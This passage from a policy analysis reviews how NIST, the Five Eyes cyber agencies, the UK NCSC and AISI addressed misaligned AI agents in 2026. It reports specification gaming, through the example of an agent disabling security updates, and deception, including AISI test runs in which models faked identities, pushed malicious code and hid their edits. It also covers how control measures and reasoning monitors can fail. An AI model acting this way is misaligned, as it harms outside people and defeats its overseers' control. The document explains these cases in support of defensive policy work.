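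Li and colleagues did cover harm without an adversary, which they call system failures. They attribute these failures to model errors, flawed agent logic or configuration, badly built tools and faulty infrastructure. They would probably count the disabled updates as an integrity violation, because they list unwanted changes to a system's configuration as an example. It is less clear which of these causes they would give, since the agent made no error by its own metric and its tools worked.

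Other responses hardly mentioned agents that misbehave without an attacker. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, named backdoors and prompt injection as the new concerns in its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It cited an analysis of an online marketplace where 824 of about 10,700 add-ons for agents were malicious or unauthorised. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, writing on behalf of computing researchers in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* (2026), mainly discussed how hard agents are to debug, audit and defend. They also said that agents with conflicting goals may use methods their operators wouldn't approve of.

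The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, praised NIST in its *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information* for recognising that AI safety and security are "inextricably linked". It also proposed letting companies share more information about AI threats without breaking antitrust law. But its examples of such information were prompt injection patterns and signs of poisoned data. An exemption based on those examples would do little for a company that discovered that a popular model disables updates.

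Respondents who left out misalignment may still take it seriously. NIST had told them they needn't answer every question, and many wrote about what they sell or study. Even so, CAISI could not assume that industry would supply the missing advice on uncompromised models unless it asked more directly.

### The official summary and the planned standards

In May 2026 NIST released its own account of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents bring "novel security threats" and that these concerns hold back adoption. They also agreed that established cyber security principles still apply but need adapting. The abstract does not mention uncompromised models or misalignment.

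It doesn't mention prompt injection or backdoors either, so the omission doesn't suggest that NIST had lost interest in misalignment in particular. A summary of comments is also a poor guide to CAISI's own view, because if most respondents wrote about prompt injection, an accurate summary has to give it the most space.

NIST's standards will matter more. In February 2026, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, and research into their security and identity. Hayum and colleagues hoped these standards would cover alignment training. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence was also working on how agents prove their identity and what they are authorized to do. Identity checks help when an impostor gives the orders, but in the uptime case they would only confirm that the right agent, with valid permission, had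 turned off the updates.

In August 2025, NIST had also proposed a series of "control overlays" for AI systems, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. This approach had wide support in the responses. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one.

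An overlay could reduce the risk from uncompromised models without mentioning it, because limits on permissions and approval for configuration changes work whatever the cause of the misbehavior. To address the risk directly, the overlay would have to include a measure that would be no use against an attacker, such as testing whether an agent breaks a rule when that is the only way to reach its goal. The January request gives NIST a clear basis for including such a test but doesn't commit NIST to it.

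The choice could affect companies that never deal with NIST. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice, since courts may use them to judge whether a company was careful, and government buyers and insurers may adopt them. If the overlays cover only attacks, a company whose agent turned off its own security updates could argue that it had followed the recognised standard and that nobody had told it to test for such behaviour.

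## May 2026: Five Eyes agencies list goal misalignment as a security risk

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) named specification gaming and deception among the security risks of AI agents. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is the source of the uptime example. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), it is the alliance's first guidance on agents and the third in a series on secure AI that began in 2023. The agencies told companies what to do about uncompromised models that misbehave, a problem NIST had asked about in January.

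### Behaviour enters the scope statement

The scope statement from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers threats to agents, vulnerabilities within them and "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". Security guidance usually covers the first two, while the third can arise without an attacker. Unlike Singapore's cyber agency, the agencies didn't exclude AI safety, and unlike NIST, they didn't require the behaviour to threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability.

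That last difference could matter for the agent that surveys only happy customers, which fails NIST's test. The agencies are concerned about shortcuts that defeat a goal's intention "or create security vulnerabilities". Read literally, this covers the survey agent, because defeating the goal's intention is enough. The agencies may not have intended this, since the passage is in a chapter on security risks. The guidance covers the server agent on either reading.

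The agencies divide the risks of agents into five categories:

- privilege risks, which come from giving an agent too much access
- design and configuration risks, such as checking permissions only when the system starts
- behaviour risks
- structural risks, which come from the connections between agents, tools and data
- accountability risks, which arise when people can't trace who or what caused an action

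One event can belong to several categories. The server agent's search for higher uptime is a behaviour risk, and its unnecessary control over update settings would be a privilege risk.

### The four behaviour risks

The agencies define behaviour risks as the ways agents may "act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". They describe four kinds, and only the last requires an attacker.

The agencies count specification gaming as goal misalignment, and give the example of an agent that disables security updates to avoid reboots. They also count over-optimisation, in which an agent takes extreme or unsafe actions because nobody has enforced clear limits. For instance, an agent told to cut storage costs might delete the company's backups. The agencies include misread instructions too, so a company doesn't have to work out whether its agent misread an order or took a shortcut.

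The second kind is deceptive behaviour. Agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception". An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or find a vulnerability and conceal it. The agencies don't name the systems or experiments they have in mind, which makes the claim harder to check. An agent that secretly does worse work was a borderline case under NIST's test, but it clearly qualifies here because the agencies count hiding "true capabilities" as deception. They don't need to show that poor code violates integrity.

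Emergent capabilities are abilities and behaviours that an agent's designers didn't plan. The agencies warn that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences, and that several agents together may become unstable. Suppose the server agent can't change update settings but can file change requests, and a second agent approves routine requests. Together they could turn off the updates, though neither has permission to do so alone. A company that tested each agent separately would probably miss this.

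The fourth kind, malicious exploitation, covers familiar attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning. The agencies add that an attacker could use a compromised agent as an insider threat, because it has legitimate access and may seem to work normally. In his response to NIST, Mallah had used nearly the same phrase to describe an agent that nobody had compromised.

### Where the agencies return to the attacker

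The scenario that introduces behaviour risks surprisingly involves a malicious insider. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install patches. The insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't a member of the privileged IT group.

This agent did what the user asked, so its objective was not misaligned. The company failed to check whether the user was allowed to make the request. Better access control would solve that problem, but it would not stop an agent that decided on its own to delete the logs. The uptime example, which is only one sentence long, would have illustrated the category better.

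Some of the other scenarios depend less on an attacker. In the accountability scenario, several agents that approve payments or update records produce an error, and nobody can work out which one caused it. The structural scenario starts with a small flaw in how agents hand tasks to one another. In the privilege and design scenarios, however, attackers compromise a component.

The agencies use "rogue agents" to mean compromised agents that spread false information or malicious plans to other agents, for example after an attacker has stolen credentials or tampered with a supplier. Searching the joint guidance for "rogue" therefore turns up nothing about the server agent. In Singapore, by contrast, a "rogue action" can result from an agent's own misunderstanding.

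The advice on incidents is also narrower than the scope statement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend procedures to detect, contain and recover from "agent compromise". Staff following a company plan written in those terms might close the case of the disabled updates once they established that nobody had broken in.

The agencies also want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. This clearly helps in the uptime case, since it gives responsibility to people who already control permissions and patching. But existing frameworks often assume an attacker, as Anthropic had complained to NIST about incident response. The agencies partly acknowledge this problem, noting that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

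The agencies recommend a method that would help to correct this, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It finds dangerous interactions in a system, including those in which no single part has failed. An analyst might begin with a loss the company wants to avoid, such as a break-in through an unpatched flaw, and then ask which actions could lead to it. "The agent turns off updates" would be on the list whatever the agent's reason. The method suits the server agent well, because none of its components has failed. The agencies recommend using STPA for safety and security concerns at the same time, so they evidently considered safety part of their subject. However, the advice comes near the end, in a chapter on future risks for security practitioners and researchers.

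### Which controls address misalignment

The guidance has more than a hundred recommendations. Many limit damage from any cause, others work only against attackers, and a smaller group deals specifically with misaligned or deceptive agents.

| Control | Main audience | Likely effect on the uptime shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing for specification gaming | Developers and vendors | Strong if the tests make patching reduce uptime |
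| Comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline | Vendors and operators | Weak if the approved objective is simply to maximise uptime |
| Flagging differences between stated intentions and observed behaviour | Vendors and operators | Weak if the agent says openly that it will turn off updates |
| Checking an agent's reports against system logs | Vendors and operators | Reveals a false claim that the server is up to date |
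| Minimum permissions | Developers, vendors and operators | Strong unless the agent needs access to update settings |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Vendors and operators | Strong if changing update settings counts as high-impact |
| Cryptographic proof that an agent's code is unmodified | Vendors and operators | None, because nobody has modified the agent |

The first and most direct control that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend is for developers to include security constraints alongside performance goals. If an agent's score in training depends only on uptime, the agent can improve it by turning off updates. Lowering the score whenever a patch is overdue removes that incentive, but the developer still has to think of the right constraint.

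The company can monitor for "goal drift" itself, but that wouldn't catch the server agent's problem, because the agent is still pursuing the goal it was given, which is to maximise uptime. The company would have to write the patching rule into the approved objective and then check the agent's actions, as well as its stated goals, against that objective.

Comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions works best against deception. If the agent reports that it is improving the server's reliability and then disables updates, a monitor could flag the mismatch. An agent that honestly announced its plan would pass this check, but anyone who read the announcement could stop it.

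The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact and likelihood as well as reversibility, which is better than using reversibility alone. But their examples of actions that need approval are system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and deletion of critical records. A company that copied this list might require approval for the reboot after an update but not for turning off updates. This would slow patching and give the agent another incentive to avoid it.

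The agencies also recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules. These are weaker if they exist only in the agent's instructions, as a case described by Crowell & Moring suggests. A few weeks before the firm's client alert of 19 May, the founder of a technology company disclosed that its agent had deleted production data while trying to fix a problem. The agent's instructions prohibited guessing and running destructive commands. The agencies' advice on hard constraints, which the agent can't override, would have been more useful there, because a server can refuse a command whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

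### Low-risk tasks only

The most restrictive advice is in the introduction, where the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They conclude that, until methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They also ask organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

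The agencies say that existing evaluations can give different results after minor rewording and only partly capture real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. An agent may also behave differently during a test. If a company can't find out in advance whether its agent will take a harmful shortcut, it makes sense to limit the damage a shortcut could do. Security teams already design networks this way, assuming that an intruder will eventually get in.

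Taken literally, the advice would rule out the server agent, at least on any important server, and much of what companies want agents for. Crowell & Moring cite the research firm Gartner's prediction that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. It is unlikely that all of them will have low-risk tasks.

The agencies don't apply the low-risk rule consistently either. They acknowledge that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend approval by several agents and a human for "high stakes actions". In their conclusion, they say organisations should begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. They most likely mean low-risk use to be the rule for now, and the other controls to be for organisations that will go beyond it anyway. The agencies could have made this clear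 by explaining what evidence would justify giving an agent a riskier task.

It is also hard to judge whether a task is "low-risk", because the risk comes from the access the agent needs. A manager might overlook that access and consider an agent suitable for keeping a server running because the work is repetitive and well defined. The agencies ask organisations to consider simpler solutions first, and an ordinary script that installs updates and reboots the server at night might be enough.

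### What a joint text shows about American and British policy

Australia published the guidance, but the text names all six agencies as co-authors, so it may also reflect US and UK policy. In its press release of 30 April, the NSA (2026) described their roles more loosely, writing that it "joins" the Australian agency and that the others are "co-sealing" the document.

On either description, CISA, the NSA and the NCSC put their names to a text that calls goal misalignment a security risk. An agency that considered the subject outside its remit would probably have objected. But joint authorship doesn't show who proposed the passage, or whether any of the three would have written it alone. It is also weak evidence of what the rest of their governments think. Neither CAISI nor the UK's AI Security Institute is an author, and the guidance is general, non-binding advice.

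The agencies' own announcements show better what each wanted to emphasise. The NSA was the most explicit. It summarised behaviour risks as goal misalignment, specification gaming, deceptive behaviour and emergent capabilities, and left out malicious exploitation, the only kind the agencies listed that needs an attacker.

CISA was less consistent about naming misalignment. Its 1 May email bulletin (CISA, 2026) mentioned "emergent behaviors" but not misalignment, while its press release, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, listed "behavioral misalignment" among the risks. The release also quoted the acting director, Nick Andersen, who linked CISA's work on AI adoption to President Trump's cyber strategy. So an American agency could warn about misalignment, at least as a cyber security issue, under an administration that had removed "safety"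 from its AI institute's name. The press release softened the advice on low-risk tasks, advising organisations to "begin with" them.

When New Zealand's cyber agency announced the Australian Signals Directorate text, it repeated the scope statement, including the words on agent behaviour. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition issued in July, kept both the scope statement and the word "only".

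### The NCSC asks companies to plan for loss of control

The UK's NCSC published a longer piece two weeks later. *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), a blog post of 15 May that New Business republished in full, summarises the joint guidance for organisations that build or use agents. The NCSC warns that agents can be hard to predict, particularly if a goal can be read in a way that wouldn't occur to a person. That describes the ambiguous instruction well and the shortcut fairly well. The post doesn't mention specification gaming or deception.

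The NCSC asked organisations to consider what would happen if an agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its intended scope or was manipulated. The first two can happen without an attacker. The NCSC considers an agent not ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. People remain accountable for the decision to deploy it and for the access they gave it.

The NCSC's blog goes further than the joint guidance on incidents. The NCSC wanted response plans to cover "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* also reported this line. The joint guidance doesn't use the phrase "loss of control", and its advice on response procedures is about compromised agents. Peter Kyle had used similar language in Munich to describe a catastrophe involving advanced AI, while the blog lists loss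 of control alongside practical matters such as temporary credentials and supplier checks.

The NCSC didn't define the phrase or explain what such a plan should contain, though its other advice suggests part of the answer. It asked organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who can stop it, and to make sure that person is able and willing to intervene. For the server agent, a plan might give an administrator the power to cancel the agent's credentials and restore the update settings from a saved copy. Neither step should depend on the agent's cooperation. The company would also need logs that the agent can't alter, which the joint guidance recommends.

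### Reception

The guidance doesn't appear to have attracted detailed published criticism. Early coverage differed over what it was about. Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026) presented it mainly as a warning about misuse and hackers. Crowell & Moring told clients that an agent may take actions that are "technically permitted but unsafe" even when it works as designed. Crowell & Moring's description is closer to the text on behaviour risks, but most of the scenarios could lead a busy reader to think the guidance is mainly about misuse and hackers.

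Lawyers also expected the guidance to have some force even though it is voluntary. Crowell & Moring suggested that it could shape the cyber security requirements that the US defence department was preparing for the AI it buys, since Congress wanted those requirements drawn from existing documents where feasible. An article in the National Law Review predicted that the guidance would influence legal duties of care. If so, a company whose agent turned off its own security updates would find it harder to claim it had no warning, because the agencies had published that example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites the guidance.

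In June the heads of the Five Eyes agencies issued a joint call to action, which NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* describes as a response to cyber risks driven by the most advanced AI. They were concerned that such models would greatly strengthen hackers, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). The call was consistent with the May guidance but shifted the focus back to attackers. In August the NCSC returned to agents' own conduct and warned of "unintended or unsanctioned activity", as MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reported.

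## July to December 2026: incidents without an attacker and the official response

The joint guidance of May 2026 warned that AI agents may deceive people, but it didn't name a case. A clear case came in late July, when agents in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive and attack people outside the test, although nobody had hijacked the agents or asked them to do this. Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public in the same weeks. Britain's cyber agency responded with much more detailed advice on controlling agents, but the advice mostly covered kinds of misbehaviour the agency had already warned about in May.

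### The test of 25 to 28 July

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes the test as routine. AISI gives an agent a cyber security challenge, such as finding protected data on a simulated network, and the agent works on it alone over many steps. This time AISI wanted to compare a new simulated network with an existing one, so it ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in all.

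In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the runs involved its own model, Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
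| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said the agents came close to succeeding in several cases because stopping them depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

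The runs in the table weren't independent, so its figure of about a fifth isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in such tests. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single sustained effort. AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and couldn't say how likely they would be elsewhere.

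AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most that a capable human attacker could do with these models. The public can't get the models in this form. The agents used the internet access AISI had given them and didn't break out of their isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems, although UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) described the summer's incidents as involving models that "escaped testing conditions".

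### A badly set task or a shortcut?

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents did these things to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. This rules out the attacker version of the uptime example, but it leaves open whether the testers gave a poor instruction or the agents took a shortcut that no sensible reading of the instruction allowed.

The instructions were arguably to blame. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards "more transgressive" solutions. It also hadn't told the agents to keep away from outsiders or to avoid deceiving people. It hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

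But in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still targeted real people. The faulty prompt doesn't explain those runs, and the missing prohibition excuses them only if operators have to list every kind of wrongdoing they don't want. A human tester with the same assignment would have known not to harass a stranger. "Shortcut" is the better description, at least for these runs.

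In July, before it discovered the incident, AISI published an analysis of cheating in its cyber evaluations. It defined cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules and that reaches a goal through a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. The server agent meets this definition because it broke the company's patching rule. Most cheating mainly spoils the test's results, but the July agents also threatened people who had nothing to do with the test.

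In August, AISI couldn't say when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they thought the people they targeted were part of a fictional scenario. Its evidence was mixed, so it investigated further.

### How AISI classed the event

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted. AISI then declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines, all within an hour of the alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI called it "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action".

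AISI therefore classed the event by its effects before it knew the cause. This order makes sense because the first steps are the same whether a criminal has taken over an agent or the agent has gone wrong by itself. The Singaporean regulator IMDA had similarly grouped agents' harms by outcome in January.

The July case was also easy to classify. The agents had no permission from the people they targeted, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of their actions broke its terms of service. The case would meet NIST's test too, since an uncompromised model threatened the integrity of other people's software. AISI's readiness to declare a security incident here doesn't show that it would do so for a server agent that quietly disabled updates on its own operator's server, using an account with permission to change those settings.

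In a separate investigation of the cause, AISI said it was analysing the event from "both a cybersecurity and an AI alignment perspective" and checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It concluded that harm may arise when capable agents exceed their authorised scope in research or other privileged settings, as well as when people deliberately misuse models. The February 2025 press release announcing the institute's new name had given only examples of deliberate misuse, though the institute had studied misalignment throughout.

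AISI's main advice to the public was "standard cyber hygiene". It encouraged organisations to get the basics right, be careful with code from outside, and require Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme, throughout their supply chains. This is good advice for a potential victim. The maintainer of an open-source project can refuse malicious code without knowing whether a criminal or a stray agent wrote it. The advice is much less useful to a company that runs its own agents. The company with the server agent could have excellent defences against outsiders and still lose its updates.

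AISI's lessons for other testers of AI models were closer to what such a company needs. It said evaluators should assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and should limit in advance how far it could get. AISI began to build finer network controls and real-time monitoring, and decided to require its teams to justify internet access each time. It also added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. An ordinary company could copy that last step by making sure its agent can reach the uptime target with the updates installed, because a target it can't reach that way gives it a reason to break the rules.

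### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber security evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the break-in among several recent incidents in which AI systems carried out unsanctioned cyber activity, although their prompts asked them only to complete an evaluation.

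Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The operators' mistake therefore mattered more here than at AISI, where the connection was intentional. It is also more excusable for a model to treat its targets as unreal when it has been told it is in a simulation.

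These incidents are especially useful evidence about detection. The fourth happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did, but left out a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no serious incidents beyond the same four.

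Few companies could search their records on this scale, and many would have no reason to try. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that specialises in AI models. An agent that only changes a setting on its owner's server would leave a much less noticeable record.

Like AISI, Anthropic described the events as both a security failure and an alignment failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed weak operational security and two alignment issues: "motivated reasoning", in which a model finds reasons for a conclusion that suits its task, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both issues in earlier documentation for its models. The account is franker than one might expect, since Anthropic could have put most of the blame on the test conditions.

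### The October studies

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of what Mythos 5 had done. The main question was whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. If so, better labelling of tests might have solved most of the problem.

AISI rebuilt the original test as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 in it again, analysed its reasoning and asked it directly about the scope of the task (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). As in July, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people.

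That last result makes it less likely that the model simply mistook real people for simulated ones, because it should then have said so when asked. AISI (2026) said that alignment failures contributed to the incident, but also that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

The replays were simulations, so Mythos 5 was right whenever it suspected this, and its attacks hurt nobody. It may also have answered the direct question by taking the scenario at face value, without believing it. The replays therefore can't establish how Mythos 5 would act if it were convinced that a target was real. But its reasons for suspecting a simulation still matter, because attacking after confirming that a target is simulated is different from attacking because the scenario feels like a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour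 as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

They also pointed out that someone who monitors an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble might relax on seeing that it thinks it is in a test. If the server agent wrote "this is probably a staging machine" before turning off updates on a live server, a monitor that looked only for harmful intentions might allow the action. A rule that blocked the change would work whatever the agent had written.

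Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they were better at recognising tests. This matters to anyone who buys an agent, because better training should carry over to ordinary use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not. In May the Five Eyes agencies had listed changing behaviour under evaluation as a form of deception.

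Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models. Newer models don't reliably behave better either. In September, AISI reported a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so the agent's actions couldn't reach a real person. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and its methods included fake identities.

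Perhaps the most practical result of the July incident is this kind of simulated test, which AISI could reuse on each new model. It checks for misbehaviour that no attacker has caused, so a model that resisted every prompt injection could still fail it. AISI's scenarios are about hacking, but the same method could check whether an agent with an uptime target disables updates.

### The NCSC's statement of 4 August

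The NCSC responded on the day AISI disclosed the incident. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, referred in a statement quoted by UK Defence Journal to models "carrying out unsanctioned actions" and in some cases showing "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet". He didn't discuss individual cases.

This was more direct than the NCSC's May blog post, which didn't mention deception, though the joint guidance the agency put its name to that month did. In August, the NCSC discussed incidents that had happened and attributed them to the models, without suggesting that a hacker was behind them.

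Whitehouse asked for strong safeguards from the start, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. He warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough". AISI's timeline supports his warning, since its staff shut everything down about an hour after the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had started three days earlier. He also recommended "established evidenced cyber security fundamentals", much as AISI had done.

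### The interim advice of 20 August

Sixteen days later the NCSC published interim advice on managing the cyber risk of agents. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, by the journalist Turner, describes the advice in detail. It is mainly for organisations that build environments where agents will have a lot of autonomy, especially if an agent's instructions, its tools or the systems it can reach could lead to unintended actions, which can happen without an attacker.

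The NCSC wants an organisation to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, which means choosing whether a person approves each action in advance, watches and intervenes, or leaves the agent to work without review. The organisation should then write down what the agent may and may not do, including "red lines" it must not cross. Turner quotes the NCSC's reminder that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits" and may interpret goals "in literal or unexpected ways". The server agent fits this description, because refusing all reboots to maximise uptime is a literal reading of its goal.

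The NCSC also identified a way for an agent to lose an instruction during a long task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software running the task may compress the earlier part of the record. An instruction such as "always keep security updates on" could disappear in the process. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone.

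Several of the technical controls match weaknesses in AISI's test closely. They would have mixed effects on the uptime shortcut.

| What the NCSC advises | The corresponding problem at AISI | Likely effect on the uptime shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections unless the agent needs them | The agents had open internet access | None, because the agent changes only its owner's server |
| Monitor agents in near real time | AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran | Strong if someone looks for weakened safeguards |
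| Set out red lines and back them with technical limits | Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone | Strong if the company thinks to include updates |
| Make an agent's activity easy for outsiders to trace | The agents invented identities | None |
| Be able to halt an agent immediately | AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert | Useful only after somebody notices |

The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction. At the lowest, an agent has unrestricted access, and at the highest it has no external connection and uses a model hosted on site. A similar scale for computing ends with dedicated hardware for the agent. These scales give companies definite targets, which the May blog didn't. But both measure how well an organisation can contain an agent, and containment does little to prevent harm within the environment where the agent runs. The server agent could still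 turn off the updates on an isolated network.

Other recommendations would help with that agent. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, named people should be responsible for it, and the security team should treat its activity like a human user's. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can supervise. This would take some planning for an agent that maintains servers, since companies often install updates at night.

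The NCSC says that ending an agent's own process may not be enough to stop it. An organisation may also have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to its model. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC also recommends separating the agent, its supporting systems and the model where possible, partly because agents might find weaknesses in the controls around them. A careless employee rarely looks for such weaknesses, so the NCSC was planning for software that can act like an intruder without an attacker being involved.

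None of these measures is specific to specification gaming. Turner's account doesn't mention testing for it or for deception, although the joint guidance had recommended testing for both. An organisation that followed the August advice would be better protected from a misaligned agent but might never find out that the agent was misaligned.

### Has the formal guidance appeared?

The NCSC said it was working with partners on formal guidance to replace the interim advice. It doesn't appear to have published the guidance by early December 2026, so it is too early to treat the August text as the agency's settled view.

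The NCSC's later posts on AI were mainly about attackers and defenders. In October, NCSC staff introduced a new AI chapter in the agency's list of research problems by describing how the latest models change what both sides can do. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November, is about protecting organisations from attacks made with AI agents, and *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, continues the theme. The agency had not necessarily dropped the subject of misbehaving agents, but criminals with better tools are a larger and more immediate problem for most of the organisations it advises.

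The incidents seem to have brought the NCSC's August advice forward and made unintended behaviour its main subject. The agency cited recent "unsanctioned or unintended activity" as its reason for acting. But CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reported that the interim advice was based on the agency's own research on agents, which had been under way for some time. The NCSC would probably have published something similar eventually.

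### Australia applies the May guidance to a real case

The Australian Signals Directorate gave the clearest example of a security agency using misalignment to explain an actual event. Its notice of 11 August was about the gym-booking assistant, not the July incidents. The assistant had done what its user asked in a way the user hadn't approved, and it couldn't undo the result. The directorate said the case highlighted the risks of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour described in the joint guidance.

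The agency advised people who use agents to keep them to low-risk tasks and review what they do, particularly when an agent deals with other people or outside services. It advised organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". A gym, for example, can't control its customers' assistants, so it has to fix its booking system. AISI's public advice had been mostly for organisations like the gym, while the NCSC's interim advice was mostly for those that run the agents.

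The three official responses differ in how much the incidents changed:

| Body | What it issued | Change in scope | Already planned or under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Incident report, tighter test controls, simulated replays | Little, because it already studied misalignment | Research on cheating and loss of control |
| NCSC | Statement and interim advice | Little since May, but more emphasis on unintended behaviour and much more detailed controls | Research on agents |
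| Australian Signals Directorate | Notice on the gym-booking case | None, because it applied a category from May | The joint guidance itself |

### The American, EU and Singaporean bodies

The effect on the other agencies is less clear. Most of their main texts on agents came before the incidents, so the scope statements in those texts can't be a reaction to them. NIST's request and IMDA's framework date from January, and Singapore's cyber agency finished its addendum in June. CISA and the NSA co-wrote the May guidance, which covers goal misalignment and deception. They could apply it to the July incidents without revising it, as Australia did in the gym case.

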